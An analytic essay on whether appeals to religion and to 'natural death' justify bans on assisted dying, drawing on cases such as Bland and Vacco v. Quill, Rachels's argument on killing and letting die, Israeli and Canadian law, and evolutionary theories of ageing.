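In ordinary speech, people often mix religious objections with objections based on nature. For *Perspectives and attitudes of South African medical professionals towards active euthanasia* (2024), Steyn and Bondo interviewed 13 doctors in 2022. Eight were Christian, two Muslim and two Hindu, and one had no religion. They worked in fields from psychiatry to critical care. The questions covered euthanasia at a patient's request and physician-assisted suicide, both of which are illegal in South Africa.

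All but one of the doctors who broadly opposed euthanasia said it was against religion or against nature. A Muslim family doctor said that God gives life and God will take it. Another Muslim family doctor said she had no power to decide that a patient should die now, and that "it is up to nature".

As a claim about nature, this is open to Hume's objection. Doctors interfere with nature whenever they treat pneumonia, and they don't usually regard the outcome as nature's decision. But the same doctor also said that medical professionals are only human, like their patients, and have no right to take a life. That suggests her real objection is to one person having such power over another. This would be a better argument than the one about nature, although a supporter would answer that the patient, not the doctor, makes the decision.

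Many of the supporters of euthanasia belonged to a religion and saw no conflict between the two. One, a Christian psychiatrist, accepted that many people would see a conflict but said he did not. Almost all the doctors, whatever their view of euthanasia, thought that suffering nobody can relieve is worse than death.

The researchers chose doctors whom they knew or whom others suggested, so the interviews can't show how common these opinions are among South African doctors. Steyn and Bondo cite larger studies in which religiosity is the strongest factor in people's attitudes to euthanasia. The interviews also show that doctors of the same faith can disagree about what it requires.

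### The vote in the House of Commons

On 11 September 2026 the House of Commons voted 286 to 270 against a bill that would have legalised assisted dying in England and Wales. The bill would have let adults with less than six months to live apply for an assisted death, and two doctors and an expert panel would have had to approve each request (Associated Press, *UK lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying*, 2026). The Commons had passed an almost identical bill by 23 votes the year before, but it failed in the House of Lords. The government took no position, so members voted according to conscience.

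Catholic bishops campaigned against the bill, and some of their objections were to assisted dying in principle. The Catholic Herald's *Bishops make final appeal to MPs to reject assisted suicide Bill* quotes Bishop Stephen Wright, who called life "a gift from God", and Bishop Philip Egan, who called the commandments not to kill and to love one's neighbour "instinctive principles in every human heart". Archbishop John Sherrington had said in July that Christ calls people to accompany the dying "to a natural death", according to the Herald's *Bishops call new assisted suicide bill "divisive and flawed"*.

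The bishops also raised practical objections, and Wright told Catholics that it was a bad bill even with "morals and ethics aside". The bishops said that old and disabled people might feel pressure to end their lives to avoid being a burden, and that palliative care, which relieves the symptoms of serious illness, is underfunded and uneven across the country. They thought the bill gave doctors too little freedom to refuse for reasons of conscience. Sherrington warned that Catholic hospices and care homes might have to close if the law did not let them opt out.

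The two kinds of objection need different answers. Parliament could write an opt-out for hospices into a bill, or pay for better palliative care before changing the law. Evidence from other countries could show that pressure on patients is rarer or more common than the bishops fear. None of this would satisfy someone who believes that only God may decide when a life ends, and Egan would presumably oppose even a law with perfect safeguards.

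A person can honestly argue in both ways, because they can have more than one reason for a view. But claims about safeguards need evidence, whoever makes them. Egan pointed out that more than 5 per cent of deaths in Canada are now assisted, but that figure doesn't measure how many of those people felt pressure to choose an assisted death. Canada also allows assisted death for some people who are not close to dying, which the English bill would not have done.

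Many people with no religious motive shared the practical worries. The Royal College of Psychiatrists had serious concerns about protecting people with mental illness. Zubir Ahmed, a surgeon and member of Parliament, told the Commons that he is wrong as often as he is right when he predicts whether a patient has six months to live. The vote totals do not show how many members opposed the bill for religious reasons, how many because of the safeguards, and how many for both.

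### Religious reasons for a law that binds everyone

A law against assisted dying applies to atheists as well as Catholics. Steyn and Bondo doubt that religion should count at all in deciding whether to have such a law. They argue that South Africa is a secular state whose constitution protects many religions, so one person's beliefs cannot override another's. The American philosopher John Rawls was less strict. He thought that on basic questions of justice, citizens owe one another reasons that people of different faiths, or none, could reasonably accept. He allowed religious arguments too, provided that citizens also offered sufficient reasons of this shared kind in due course.

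The case for some such limit is easy to see from a patient's point of view. If an atheist dying of cancer asks why the law forbids a doctor to help her die, the answer that her life belongs to God gives her no reason she can accept. A law that permitted assisted dying would not require a Catholic patient to use it.

Nicholas Wolterstorff, a Christian philosopher, objected that Rawls's limit is unfair to believers. Many of them think they have a duty to base their decisions about justice on their faith, so requiring them to set it aside is not neutral. Martin Luther King argued against segregation in openly religious terms, and few people now wish he had kept his faith out of it. Secular arguments also start from premises that many citizens reject, such as the claim that everyone has a right to choose when to die. Legalisation also affects people who do not choose to die. A frail patient may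 feel she now has to justify staying alive, and a hospice may have to allow on its premises something its staff consider killing.

Wolterstorff is right that believers may speak and vote as their faith leads them, and that secular premises need a defence too. But people could accept King's case against segregation without sharing his faith, because anyone can see what is wrong with treating people as inferior on account of their race. The argument that God owns human life, by contrast, depends entirely on the premise that God exists. The arguments about dignity and pressure on patients do not have this problem.

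A believer can test the argument from God's authority by imagining a country where most voters are Jehovah's Witnesses and the law bans blood transfusions on the ground that God forbids them. A Catholic who needed blood after an accident would object that she does not accept the command and that the law should not make her die for it. An atheist patient can make the same kind of objection to a ban on assisted dying if its only ground is that life belongs to God. The Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith would answer that its case differs because reason can recognise the value of life without revelation. Defenders of the ban then have to show by reason that the value of life rules out helping a dying person who asks to die.

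## Letting nature take its course and "natural death"

Many people who oppose assisted dying, including the Catholic bishops, accept that a doctor may switch off a dying patient's ventilator. They often explain the difference by what kills the patient:

1. A doctor who stops treatment lets the patient die of the disease, whereas a doctor who gives a lethal drug kills the patient.
2. Killing a patient is wrong, or at least much harder to justify than letting one die.
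3. So a doctor may stop treatment in cases where giving a lethal drug would be wrong.

Letting someone die means not preventing a death that has another cause, such as a disease. A natural death is one that people attribute to disease or age rather than to a human act.

The first step is harder to establish than it looks. Suppose a man whose lungs have failed dies on Tuesday, minutes after his doctor switches off his ventilator. He would have been alive on Wednesday if his lungs had worked or if the doctor had left the machine on. Someone who calls the disease the cause of his death has to explain why the doctor's act was not also a cause.

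### Tony Bland's feeding tube

Anthony Bland was 17 when he went to support Liverpool at the Hillsborough football ground on 15 April 1989. In the disaster that day, the pressure of the crowd collapsed his lungs and deprived his brain of oxygen. He never regained consciousness. His brain stem still worked, so he breathed without a ventilator and was legally alive, but he could not see, hear or feel anything, and the medical experts agreed that he never would. Because he couldn't swallow, nurses fed him through a tube. After more than three years, his doctors and parents wanted to stop the feeding and the antibiotics. A coroner warned that stopping them might be a crime, so the hospital trust asked the courts to declare it lawful.

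The request reached the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, where all five judges allowed the doctors to stop feeding Bland (*Airedale NHS Trust v Bland*, 1993). The hospital's barrister had argued that the doctors wished to allow Bland's original condition to return and "nature to take its course". James Munby, appearing for the Official Solicitor on Bland's behalf, replied that Bland would die from the withdrawal of food, not from his condition or the Hillsborough disaster. He compared withdrawing food to cutting a mountaineer's rope.

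Lord Goff, who gave the fullest reasons, classed the withdrawal as an omission. He thought stopping life support was no different from never starting it, since in both cases the doctor declines to prevent a death. He then imagined an intruder who maliciously switches off a patient's machine. The intruder may make the same movement as a doctor, but what he does is not an omission because he interferes with treatment that someone else is providing.

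If the same movement can be an omission when a doctor makes it and an act when an intruder does, the difference can't lie in what happens to the patient's body. Goff acknowledged this, explaining that stopping life support may be consistent with a doctor's duty to care for the patient, while for reasons of policy the law does not count a lethal injection as part of that duty. He added that when a doctor's treatment is lawful, the patient's death is "regarded in law as exclusively caused by the injury or disease". He applied this even to painkillers that a doctor knows will shorten a dying patient's life.

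On this account, judges first decide whether the doctor acted lawfully and, if so, name the disease as the cause of death. This is a workable legal rule, but it means nobody can defend the doctor by saying that the disease caused the death. Lord Mustill, who agreed with the result, objected to arguments that used the cause of death to show that the doctors' conduct was lawful. If stopping the feeding were unlawful, he said, it would obviously be the cause of death, as the doctors intended it to be. He wanted the court to avoid soothing phrases such as "letting nature take its course" because they "conceal both the ethical and the legal issues".

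Munby's argument was strongest on the feeding. Like Bland, a baby can't feed itself, and a parent who stopped feeding a healthy baby could not blame nature for its death. The judges answered that food benefits the baby, whereas Bland could no longer benefit from anything. Lord Browne-Wilkinson added that doctors may treat an unconscious patient only while treatment is in his best interests, so once they reasonably concluded that it was not, they had no right to continue. These reasons about benefit, consent and duty may well be good ones, but they don't depend on an appeal to nature.

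Several judges were uneasy. Browne-Wilkinson said his conclusion would seem "almost irrational" to some people, because the law allowed Bland to die over weeks from lack of food but did not allow a doctor to end his life at once. He found it difficult to give them a moral answer. Bland died on 3 March 1993.

### Vacco v. Quill

Three New York doctors and three dying patients challenged the state's ban on assisting suicide, arguing that it treated similar patients differently. A dying patient on life support could hasten her death by having the machine removed, but an equally ill patient who needed no machine could not ask a doctor for lethal medication. The trial judge thought it reasonable to distinguish "allowing nature to take its course" from intentionally using artificial means to cause death. An appeals court disagreed and held that ending life support "is nothing more nor less than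 assisted suicide".

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Vacco v. Quill* (1997), all nine justices sided with the state. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, writing for five of them, relied on cause and intention. He wrote that a patient who refuses treatment dies of an underlying disease, but one who takes lethal medication "is killed by that medication". He also argued that a doctor who withdraws treatment may intend only to respect the patient's wishes, while one who assists a suicide must intend the patient's death.

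The argument from intention does not fit every case. Rehnquist said only that the doctor "may" have the more innocent intention, and he acknowledged in a footnote that the intentions will not always differ. Some patients refuse a ventilator because they want to die, and New York still allowed them to refuse it. In Bland's case, Browne-Wilkinson said there could be no real doubt that the purpose of stopping the feeding was to bring about death, but he found it lawful.

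Rehnquist also wrote that the right to refuse treatment comes from the traditional right to bodily integrity and freedom from unwanted touching, not from a right to hasten death. This explains the law better than the claim about causes does. A doctor must stop ventilating a competent patient who refuses it, even if she would recover and her reasons are poor, because continuing would mean treating her against her will.

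But bodily integrity does not explain why a doctor may not give lethal medication to a patient who asks for it, since he would not be touching her against her will. Rehnquist justified that prohibition by citing New York's other interests, which included preserving life, keeping doctors in the role of healers and protecting vulnerable people from prejudice and financial pressure. Because the Court found that no fundamental right was at stake, New York needed only a rational basis for its distinction and did not have to show that these interests outweighed the patients'. The decision therefore shows that a legislature may distinguish between the two kinds of death, but not that the distinction is morally sound.

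### Rachels's two cousins

The American philosopher James Rachels (1975), in *Active and Passive Euthanasia*, argued that the distinction has no moral importance in itself. He imagined two men who will each inherit money if a six-year-old cousin dies. Smith drowns his cousin in the bath. Jones goes into the bathroom meaning to do the same, but sees the boy slip, hit his head and fall face down in the water. Jones stands by, ready to push the boy's head under if necessary, and watches him drown. The argument is:

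1. The two cases are alike except that Smith kills the child and Jones lets him die.
2. Jones behaves no better than Smith.
3. If killing were in itself worse than letting die, Jones would have behaved better than Smith.
4. So killing is not in itself worse than letting die.
5. So a doctor who kills a patient for humane reasons does nothing worse, in itself, than one who lets a patient die for the same reasons.

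Rachels thought people believe otherwise because most of the killings they hear about are murders, while most of the cases of letting die involve well-meaning doctors.

Rachels also argued that the usual doctrine leads to cruelty. A man with throat cancer, in pain that nobody can relieve, asks his doctor to end it. If the doctor only withholds treatment, to spare him suffering, the man may suffer for longer than if the doctor had killed him. Rachels's other example came from hospitals of the time, where parents and doctors sometimes let a baby with Down's syndrome die by refusing a simple operation on a blocked intestine. Babies with the syndrome but no blockage lived. Whatever one thinks those babies' lives were worth, he said, the state of their intestines was irrelevant. This second example does not depend on any view about euthanasia. The babies should have had the operation, and the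 phrase "let the baby die" made that easier to overlook.

Rachels also answered the claim that the cancer, not the doctor, causes death when treatment stops. He argued that letting someone die is something a doctor does, just as a person can insult someone by not shaking hands. A doctor who deliberately let a patient die of an easily curable illness could not excuse himself by saying that the illness killed the patient. He added that people want to avoid causing a death because death is normally a great evil, but that this reason no longer applies if everyone has agreed that a patient's death would be no worse than his continued life.

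In his last point, he overlooks that someone may object to killing because it violates a person's rights, and not only because death is bad for that person. This objection is much weaker when the patient has asked to die, but a defender of the distinction can say that nobody can waive the right to life.

### Replies to Rachels

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* reports objections to each of the first three premises. Scott Hill denies that the two cases are otherwise alike, because Jones could have chosen either to kill or to let die, whereas Smith had only the first option. He imagines a third man who finds his cousin already drowning and kills him anyway. Hill thinks this man behaves worse than either Smith or Jones, and that the best explanation is that killing is worse than letting die.

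Frances Kamm doubts that Smith and Jones are morally equal. She thinks it would be permissible for others to kill Smith, but not Jones, if doing so would bring the child back to life. Her argument won't convince people who don't share this intuition.

Shelly Kagan objects to the third premise. Rachels assumes that if a factor matters morally, it must make a difference in every pair of cases otherwise alike. But a factor may matter in one setting and not in another. Jones's motive is so bad that people may judge him as harshly for letting someone die as they would for killing.

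Two cases in which the agent has a good motive support Kagan. A driver hurrying to save two people may leave a third to die by the roadside, but most people think she may not run over someone in her way. Persson and Savulescu (2005), in *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid*, give a similar example of common-sense morality, although they reject the principle behind it. The motive and the number of deaths are the same in both cases, so the difference between killing and letting die seems to matter here.

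Warren Quinn explained how this could be true even if Smith and Jones are equally bad. On his view, it takes stronger reasons to justify killing than letting die, but unjustified killing and unjustified letting die can be equally bad. He compared this to privacy. The police can enter a home on grounds that would not justify entry by an ordinary citizen, yet an unjustified break-in by the police is no better than one by a burglar.

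These replies show that Rachels did not prove his general conclusion. They do less to show that doctors may not kill patients who ask to die. The person in the driver's way wants to live and has not consented, and Quinn requires stronger reasons to override that person's right. A patient who asks for a lethal drug is not relying on that right. Comparing killing with letting die does not settle whether she can give it up.

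### Who supplied the aid

Jeff McMahan took up Goff's problem of the doctor and the intruder in *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid* (1993). He aimed partly to find factual criteria for killing and letting die in cases where someone removes life-saving aid. In one of his examples, a firefighter puts a net under a man who has jumped from a burning building. If the man's enemy pulls the net away, the enemy kills him, whereas if the firefighter moves it to catch two other people, she lets him die.

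McMahan's explanation is that an agent who withdraws aid lets the person die if the agent provided the aid, did not cause the person's need for it, and withdraws it while the person still depends on more of it or before it has begun to work. A doctor who switches off a ventilator on behalf of the hospital that supplied it therefore lets the patient die, while an intruder kills her, because the aid was not his. McMahan also considers a rescuer who pushes away a drowning man because the man has panicked and is about to drown them both. He thinks it would be absurd if starting the rescue made the rescuer a killer.

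Persson and Savulescu reply that this supposedly factual account includes a moral judgment. McMahan counts aid as still in progress if it uses resources that "properly belong to the Provider", and what properly belongs to someone depends on that person's rights. They suspect that he classifies these cases as letting die because the withdrawals are permissible. They also point out that, on his account, a man who removes the fish from his aquarium lets the ones he bred die but kills one that got in from the sea.

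Persson and Savulescu's own test, which doesn't depend on rights, is roughly that a person lets something happen if it would also have happened had she made no decision at all. A mother who doesn't feed her baby lets it die, because it would also have died if she had been unconscious. By the same test, a doctor who removes a feeding tube causes the patient's death, even if an underlying disease kills the patient. They conclude that Bland's death was active euthanasia, but not that it was wrong, since they think it absurd that doctors might have to continue treatment they were never obliged to start.

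But their test, which ignores rights, separates cases that nobody has a good reason to separate. They accept that Bland's doctors would merely have let him die if they had left the tube in place and not replaced an empty bag of food. Browne-Wilkinson had already rejected such "intolerably fine distinctions". McMahan's test gives more sensible results because it considers what belongs to whom. Neither test helps someone who hopes that a fact about natural causes will show which withdrawals are permissible.

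Others have tried to defend the usual view of withdrawal. Bronner (2018), in *Two Ways to Kill a Patient*, distinguishes two senses of "killing" and "causing death" and argues that in one of them a doctor who withdraws treatment does neither. According to the encyclopedia, it is still unclear how to specify this narrower sense of causing. The dissertation *Killing and Allowing to Die* draws the distinction in more medical terms. An agent kills by creating a new lethal condition in the patient's body, and allows the patient to die by removing or withholding something that was delaying the "natural history" of a lethal condition the patient already had.

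This is probably the clearest factual meaning anyone has given to "letting nature take its course", but it also shows that the phrase settles little about whether an act is right. An intruder who switches off a ventilator creates no new lethal condition, so by this definition he allows the patient to die. That result is consistent with the dissertation's view that allowing someone to die is sometimes wrong.

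### What is left for nature to do

Imagine three patients with the same lung disease, each on a ventilator. After careful thought, the first asks her doctor to switch it off, and he does. An intruder who wants the second patient's money switches off hers. The third wants to live and could recover, but her doctor switches off her ventilator because he dislikes her. All three die of the disease after someone switches off the ventilator. To tell the innocent case from the two murders, we have to know whether the patient agreed, what the person who switched off the ventilator intended and what he owed her. Once we know those things, saying that nature took its course adds nothing.

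The harder comparison is with a fourth patient, just as ill and just as certain, who is not on a machine and asks for a lethal drug. She consents as fully as the first patient did, and her doctor may have the same compassionate motive. Here the cause of death may matter for the practical reason that doctors make mistakes. In 1976 the New Jersey Supreme Court allowed Karen Ann Quinlan's father to have her ventilator removed. Her doctors had thought she could not survive without it, but she breathed on her own and lived another nine years without regaining consciousness. A lethal drug would have left no chance of discovering that the prognosis was wrong.

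A rule that permits only withdrawing treatment also limits the harm from abuse, because it can't lead to the death of anyone who doesn't depend on treatment. These are sensible reasons for caution, but they don't apply equally to every patient. Once Bland's doctors stopped feeding him, his death was as certain as if they had given him a drug. A slower death may also be worse for a patient in severe pain.

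### The woodchopper and the timer

Jewish law contains an older version of the distinction. Moses Isserles, a sixteenth-century rabbi in Kraków, wrote glosses on Joseph Karo's code of Jewish law, the *Shulchan Aruch*. In one of them he considers a person who is slow to die. He rules that nobody may hasten the death, for instance by moving the person or taking away the pillow, even though some people believed that pillows containing the feathers of certain birds prolonged dying. But if something is delaying the soul's departure, such as the noise of someone chopping wood near the house or salt on the dying person's tongue, others may remove it. He reasons that this only removes an obstacle and is not an action on the person at all.

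He was asking about more than whether something delays death. The feathers were thought to delay it just as the noise did, but people could not remove the pillow without disturbing the dying person. Salt is an intermediate case, and a later commentator, David HaLevi Segal, questioned whether anyone may remove it, since doing so also moves the person.

Modern rabbis have disagreed about whether a ventilator is more like the woodchopper or the pillow. Haim David Halevy, a chief rabbi of Tel Aviv, compared it to the salt and allowed doctors to disconnect it from a dying patient. Eliezer Waldenberg thought it was forbidden to disconnect a patient who still showed signs of life, but suggested fitting ventilators with timers, so that doctors could examine the patient when the machine stopped and decide whether to restart it. Isserles's gloss can't settle this disagreement, because a ventilator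 delays death, as he thought the noise did, but is also attached to the patient's body.

Israel's parliament adopted a similar compromise. A committee that included doctors, secular ethicists and rabbis agreed on most questions about the care of the dying but not on withdrawing ventilation, and the idea of a timer narrowed the disagreement. The State of Israel's *The Dying Patient Law, 2005* (2005) covers patients whom doctors expect to die within six months. As the Brookdale Institute's *The Dying Patient Act* explains, active euthanasia remains illegal, but patients can direct doctors not to treat them at the end of life. Doctors may not stop a continuous treatment if this is likely to cause death, even when the patient asks them to. They may choose not to resume a continuous treatment that has been interrupted, provided nobody interrupted it unlawfully, and they may decline to begin the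 next round of a periodic treatment such as dialysis. A timer would turn ventilation into a periodic treatment, so doctors would not have to reset it when it ran out.

In Bland's case, Browne-Wilkinson had mentioned almost the same device, a clock that someone must reset every 12 hours. He argued that switching off a ventilator should not count as a positive act, since doctors could get the same result by failing to reset the clock. The Israeli committee accepted that the results were the same, but thought the difference between switching off a ventilator and not resetting it was important enough to justify building the device.

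The rule is hard to reconcile with the law's own principles. Section 2 makes the patient's medical condition, wishes and degree of suffering the only considerations in deciding on treatment. If two patients were alike in all of these, one could still end her treatment by refusing her next dialysis session while the other had to stay on a ventilator because it runs continuously. The rule also gives patients a reason to refuse ventilation that might help them, because they may not be able to stop it later. Lord Lowry made a related point in Bland's case, that a law distinguishing between withholding and abandoning treatment would protect a doctor who never tried a treatment but not one who tried it and found that it failed.

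A defender can say that the rule was never meant to rest on the patient's interests alone. *End-of-Life Care in Israel* (2012) argues that the law moved Israel from an approach based on patients' rights to one based on doctors' duties and the sanctity of life. If a doctor believes that God forbids him to end a life, it matters whether he has to press the switch himself, and the timer lets him avoid acting against his conscience. It is less clear why a patient should stay on a ventilator for his sake when another doctor would be willing to disconnect her.

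The timers do not seem to have come into ordinary use, and without them the compromise has little practical effect. In the Jerusalem Post's *Timer to turn off patient ventilators in hospitals being tested*, a doctor named Sprung said that technical problems had plagued the timers and that he couldn't predict when they would be available. There is no good evidence that hospitals have adopted them since. Gilbar and Karako-Eyal (2018) interviewed Israeli doctors and found that practice differed from the legal limits on withdrawing ventilation, especially when doctors had to respond to a patient's request. Interviews can't show how often this happens.

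### Canada's "reasonably foreseeable" natural death

In 2015 Canada's Supreme Court struck down the complete ban on assisted dying, and in 2016 Parliament legalised it for adults with a serious and incurable condition who were suffering intolerably. The law also required that the person's "natural death has become reasonably foreseeable", though doctors did not have to estimate how long the person had left.

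The word "natural" in this phrase requires doctors to consider how the patient would die if nobody helped her to. Without it, everyone who met the other conditions would meet this one too, because an assisted death is foreseeable once doctors have approved it.

"Reasonably foreseeable" was much less clear, since everyone can foresee dying of something. In 2017 an Ontario judge heard the case of AB, a woman in her late seventies with severe osteoarthritis. One of her doctors hesitated because arthritis was not going to kill her. The judge ruled that her natural death was reasonably foreseeable anyway, because it did not have to result from a particular terminal disease and doctors could consider her age and general health. A woman of 45 with the same arthritis and pain would probably not have qualified, because the test roughly measured how close a person was to death from any cause.

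In Quebec, Jean Truchon and Nicole Gladu challenged the requirement that a person be close to death. Truchon had cerebral palsy and had lost the use of his only working limb in 2012. Gladu had severe after-effects of childhood polio. Both met the other conditions. In *Truchon v. Attorney General of Canada* (2019), Justice Christine Baudouin held that the requirement violated their rights to life, liberty, security and equality. The federal government had defended it as a protection for vulnerable people, but Baudouin answered that doctors could assess each person's capacity and consent without treating everyone who was not near death as too vulnerable to decide. Neither the federal government nor Quebec appealed.

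In 2021 Canada's Parliament dropped the requirement that an applicant's natural death be "reasonably foreseeable", but kept the phrase to sort applicants for assisted death into two tracks. People whose natural death is reasonably foreseeable have no fixed waiting period. For everyone else, the assessment must take at least 90 days and involve someone with expertise in the condition. Doctors must also make sure that these applicants know about other ways to relieve their suffering, including disability support, and have seriously considered them. Health Canada counted 16,499 assisted deaths in 2024, about 5 per cent of all deaths. Around 96 per cent were on the first track.

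The extra safeguards make sense because someone who might live for another 30 years has more to lose from a mistake, and more time for treatment or better support to change her mind. Both reasons depend on how long she has left to live, so a prognosis in months, such as the six-month limit in the recent English bills, would work just as well.

Some disability organisations think Parliament should have kept the original requirement, and in 2025 a United Nations committee on disability rights urged Canada to abolish the second track. They argue that when people who are not dying can get help to die only if they are ill or disabled, the law implies that the lives of ill and disabled people are less worth living. They also fear that some people will choose death because they can't get housing or care. These are serious objections to the second track, but they concern equality and social support,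 and give no reason to think a natural death is better than an assisted one.

### What goes on the death certificate

Terminally ill adults in Washington State have been able to get lethal medication from a doctor since 2009. The Death with Dignity Act requires the death certificate to "list the underlying terminal disease as the cause of death", and the state's health department tells doctors and coroners to record the manner of death as natural and not to mention the Act. Yet in *Vacco*, Rehnquist had distinguished assisted suicide from the refusal of treatment on the ground that a patient who takes such medication is killed by it.

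Washington has good reasons for its rule, which protects the family's privacy and keeps the patient's cancer in the cancer statistics. The disease also helps explain the death, because without it the patient would not have qualified for the medication and probably would not have wanted it. But a disease can lead to a suicide outside the Act in the same way, and officials do not record that death as natural. The difference is that one patient followed the legal procedure. Under another section of the Act, a death that complies with the Act does not legally count as suicide or homicide.

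The Netherlands has the opposite rule. A Dutch doctor who helps a patient to die may not certify the death as natural, and must report it to a municipal pathologist so that a committee can review whether the doctor followed the law. If two patients with the same cancer took the same medication in Seattle and Amsterdam, officials would record a natural death in Seattle and an unnatural one in Amsterdam. They would agree about what had happened in the patients' bodies, but Washington's officials use "natural" for a death that needs no criminal investigation, while the Dutch rule ensures that the doctor's conduct is reviewed.

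In Canada's law, "natural" does describe a cause, because doctors have to predict whether disease or age would soon kill the patient. On Washington's certificates, and under Goff's rule that the disease is the sole cause of death whenever treatment is lawful, attributing a death to disease mainly records a decision that nobody is to blame. That decision may be correct. A doctor who disconnects a ventilator at a patient's request has done nothing wrong, because the patient was entitled to refuse it. But the word "natural" on the certificate doesn't prove the doctor innocent, because the officials who wrote it had already decided that he was.

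## Ageing and the idea of a natural lifespan

When a woman of 95 dies in her sleep, her family may say that she died a natural death and find some comfort in it. Few people would say this of a woman of 30 who died of cancer, although no human act caused her death either. Here "natural" means something like "at the proper time". Some writers infer that medicine should help people reach old age but should not try to postpone death indefinitely.

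### Callahan's completed life

The best-known proposal of this kind is in *Setting Limits* (1987) by Daniel Callahan, an American philosopher who co-founded the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute. Callahan worried about the rising cost of caring for old people and proposed that doctors stop trying to postpone death once a patient has reached the end of what he called a natural life span. After that point, the government would pay to relieve suffering but not to extend life. The Texas Observer (1987) reported that he wanted Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, to favour long-term care over hospitals and critical care. He opposed euthanasia and assisted suicide.

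Callahan defined a "natural life span" by a person's biography, although the term sounds biological. In a passage quoted in The New York Review of Books, he wrote that people reach it when they have achieved most of life's possibilities, such as work, love and raising a family. He thought this usually happens by the late seventies or early eighties.

Facts about cells and genes can neither confirm nor refute a standard of this sort. But such a standard is a poor limit on the aims of medicine, because the opportunities in a life depend partly on how long it lasts. If people stayed healthy until 130, they might train for a second profession at 70, and someone who died at 80 would leave a lot undone.

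The standard also fits some individuals badly. A refugee who started university at 60 may still have much of what she hoped for ahead of her at 80. A man of 55 with a finished career and grown children may already have had everything on Callahan's list, but nobody would refuse him antibiotics, because a complete life can still be worth continuing. A public programme has to use age, which is only a rough guide to whether a life is complete.

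Callahan later appealed to nature more directly in *Nature Knew What It Was Doing* (2007), an essay for the online magazine Cato Unbound. He wrote that everyone thought his baby's death tragic, but nobody thought so of his mother's death from cancer at 86. He is right that dying in infancy is much worse, but it doesn't follow that his mother lost nothing by dying when she did. The essay ends with a claim biologists can check, which is that nature arranged, through natural selection, for everyone to grow old and die because this was necessary for the species' "survival and vitality".

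### Kass on the benefits of a limit

Leon Kass, a physician and philosopher who chaired President George W. Bush's council on bioethics, argued that mortality is good for the individual. His essay *L'Chaim and Its Limits* (First Things, 2001) takes its title from the Hebrew toast "to life". Kass asked whether a longer healthy life would be good for the person living it, setting aside worries about overcrowding and who could afford the treatments.

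Kass gave four reasons to doubt it. People might lose interest in what they do. Without a deadline, many would not take life seriously or attempt anything worthwhile. They might love each other and beautiful things less if neither they nor those things were going to perish. And they could not show the nobility of people who give their lives for, or spend their limited time on, something better than survival. Kass found Homer's immortal gods shallow and frivolous compared with Homer's mortals.

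Kass argued mainly against immortality, but he believed that modest extensions lead toward it. He thought anyone offered ten more healthy years would accept them and then want ten more, and he could find no principle for deciding where to stop. He also doubted that twenty extra years would make life proportionately better.

England provides some evidence about the effect of living twenty years longer. In the mid-nineteenth century, a 20-year-old there could expect to live to about 60, and today a 20-year-old can expect to live past 80. Nobody has shown that the English became less serious, loving or brave as a result. Kass himself allowed that the best kinds of friends, and people who want to understand the world, might simply gain from more time. His point about nobility also applies less widely than he suggested. People who did not age could still die in a fire, and a firefighter who could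 expect another 500 years would risk more by entering a burning building than firefighters do now.

Kass's argument about renewal is harder to answer. He thought that most people eventually stop seeing the world with fresh eyes, however healthy they are, and that hope and boldness return with each new generation, so the old must make way. In support, he asked whether natural selection might have set the human lifespan because a lifespan of that length helps people to perpetuate their families, communities and species.

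### Why animals age

The idea that ageing exists to make way for the young goes back to the German biologist August Weismann, who suggested in the 1880s that natural selection had produced death to remove worn-out individuals. The British biologist Peter Medawar objected that this is circular, because it assumes that older animals are worn out, which is what a theory of ageing has to explain. If they were not worn out, removing them would bring no obvious benefit. An animal that stayed fit and kept breeding would also leave more offspring than one that died at a set age, so its genes would spread.

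Medawar's own explanation, from the early 1950s, starts from the fact that animals would die even if they never aged. Suppose that the members of a species do not age, that they start breeding at 20 and continue at a steady rate until they die, and that accidents, predators and infections kill 5 per cent of them every year. The chance of surviving to a given age is then 0.95 raised to the power of that age in years.

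| Age | Still alive, out of 1,000 born | Share of all offspring born after this age |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 358 | 100% |
| 40 | 129 | 36% |
| 80 | 17 | 5% |

A mutation that kills the animals carrying it at 20 leaves them with no offspring, and natural selection quickly removes it. One that kills them at 80 reduces their offspring by only about 5 per cent, because fewer than 2 in 100 would have lived that long anyway. Selection against it is therefore weak, even though these animals are still fertile at 80.

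*Can aging be programmed?* (Kowald and Kirkwood, 2016) describes three theories that build on this idea. In Medawar's theory, harmful mutations that act late in life accumulate because selection removes them slowly. The frequency of a dominant mutation, which does harm even in a single copy, settles at roughly the rate at which new copies arise divided by the share of offspring lost because of it. In the paper's example, a mutation that kills at 80 would become about eight times as common as one that kills at 40.

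George Williams argued in 1957 that selection can actively favour a gene that causes harm in old age. For example, a gene might raise fertility by 10 per cent between the ages of 20 and 40 but kill every carrier who reaches 80. If the species produces 64 per cent of its offspring between those ages, carriers gain about 6.4 per cent in offspring and lose about 4.6 per cent by dying at 80, so the gene spreads. A possible human example is the APOE-ε4 variant, which raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease and heart disease. Mc Auley (2024), in *The evolution of ageing*, reports a study of 795 Tsimane women, who live by foraging and farming in Bolivia. Those with two copies of the variant had more children than the others.

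Thomas Kirkwood proposed the third theory in 1977. An animal has limited energy, and it can't use the energy it needs for repairing its body to grow or reproduce. Since something will probably kill it before long, it does best to repair itself only well enough to last the years it is likely to live. In mathematical models of this trade-off, the level of repair that leaves the most offspring is always lower than the level that would prevent ageing.

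On all three theories, ageing results from weak selection late in life or is a side effect of something useful earlier, and natural selection has not designed a proper lifespan for anyone. The calculation also depends on how dangerous the world is. If the yearly risk were 1 per cent instead of 5, about 45 per cent of the animals would reach 80, and selection would act far more strongly against a mutation that killed them at that age. But safer species do not necessarily evolve to age more slowly. *Timing of mortality during development alters the evolution of aging* (2025) points out that in later models they do so only under certain conditions, for example when the outside dangers change with an animal's age.

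### The case for programmed ageing

Some biologists still think ageing is an adaptation. *Methylation clocks for evaluation of anti-aging interventions* argues that the genes regulating lifespan have hardly changed in a billion years, which suggests that they do something useful. It also points out that many animals live longer when food is short, so when food is plentiful they must be living shorter lives than they could. But Kirkwood's theory can explain this too. In a famine, an animal may leave more offspring in the end if it spends less energy on breeding and more on repair until food returns. Mc Auley thinks the evidence for this explanation is still unclear.

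Others argue that ageing helps a population to evolve faster. Kowald and Kirkwood tested one version of this idea by simulating a population on a grid, where each individual inherited its parent's maximum lifespan with a small random change. Three runs started with maximum lifespans of 20, 50 and 100 years. In every run the maximum rose over 50,000 simulated years, even though Kowald and Kirkwood regularly changed which genes were advantageous.

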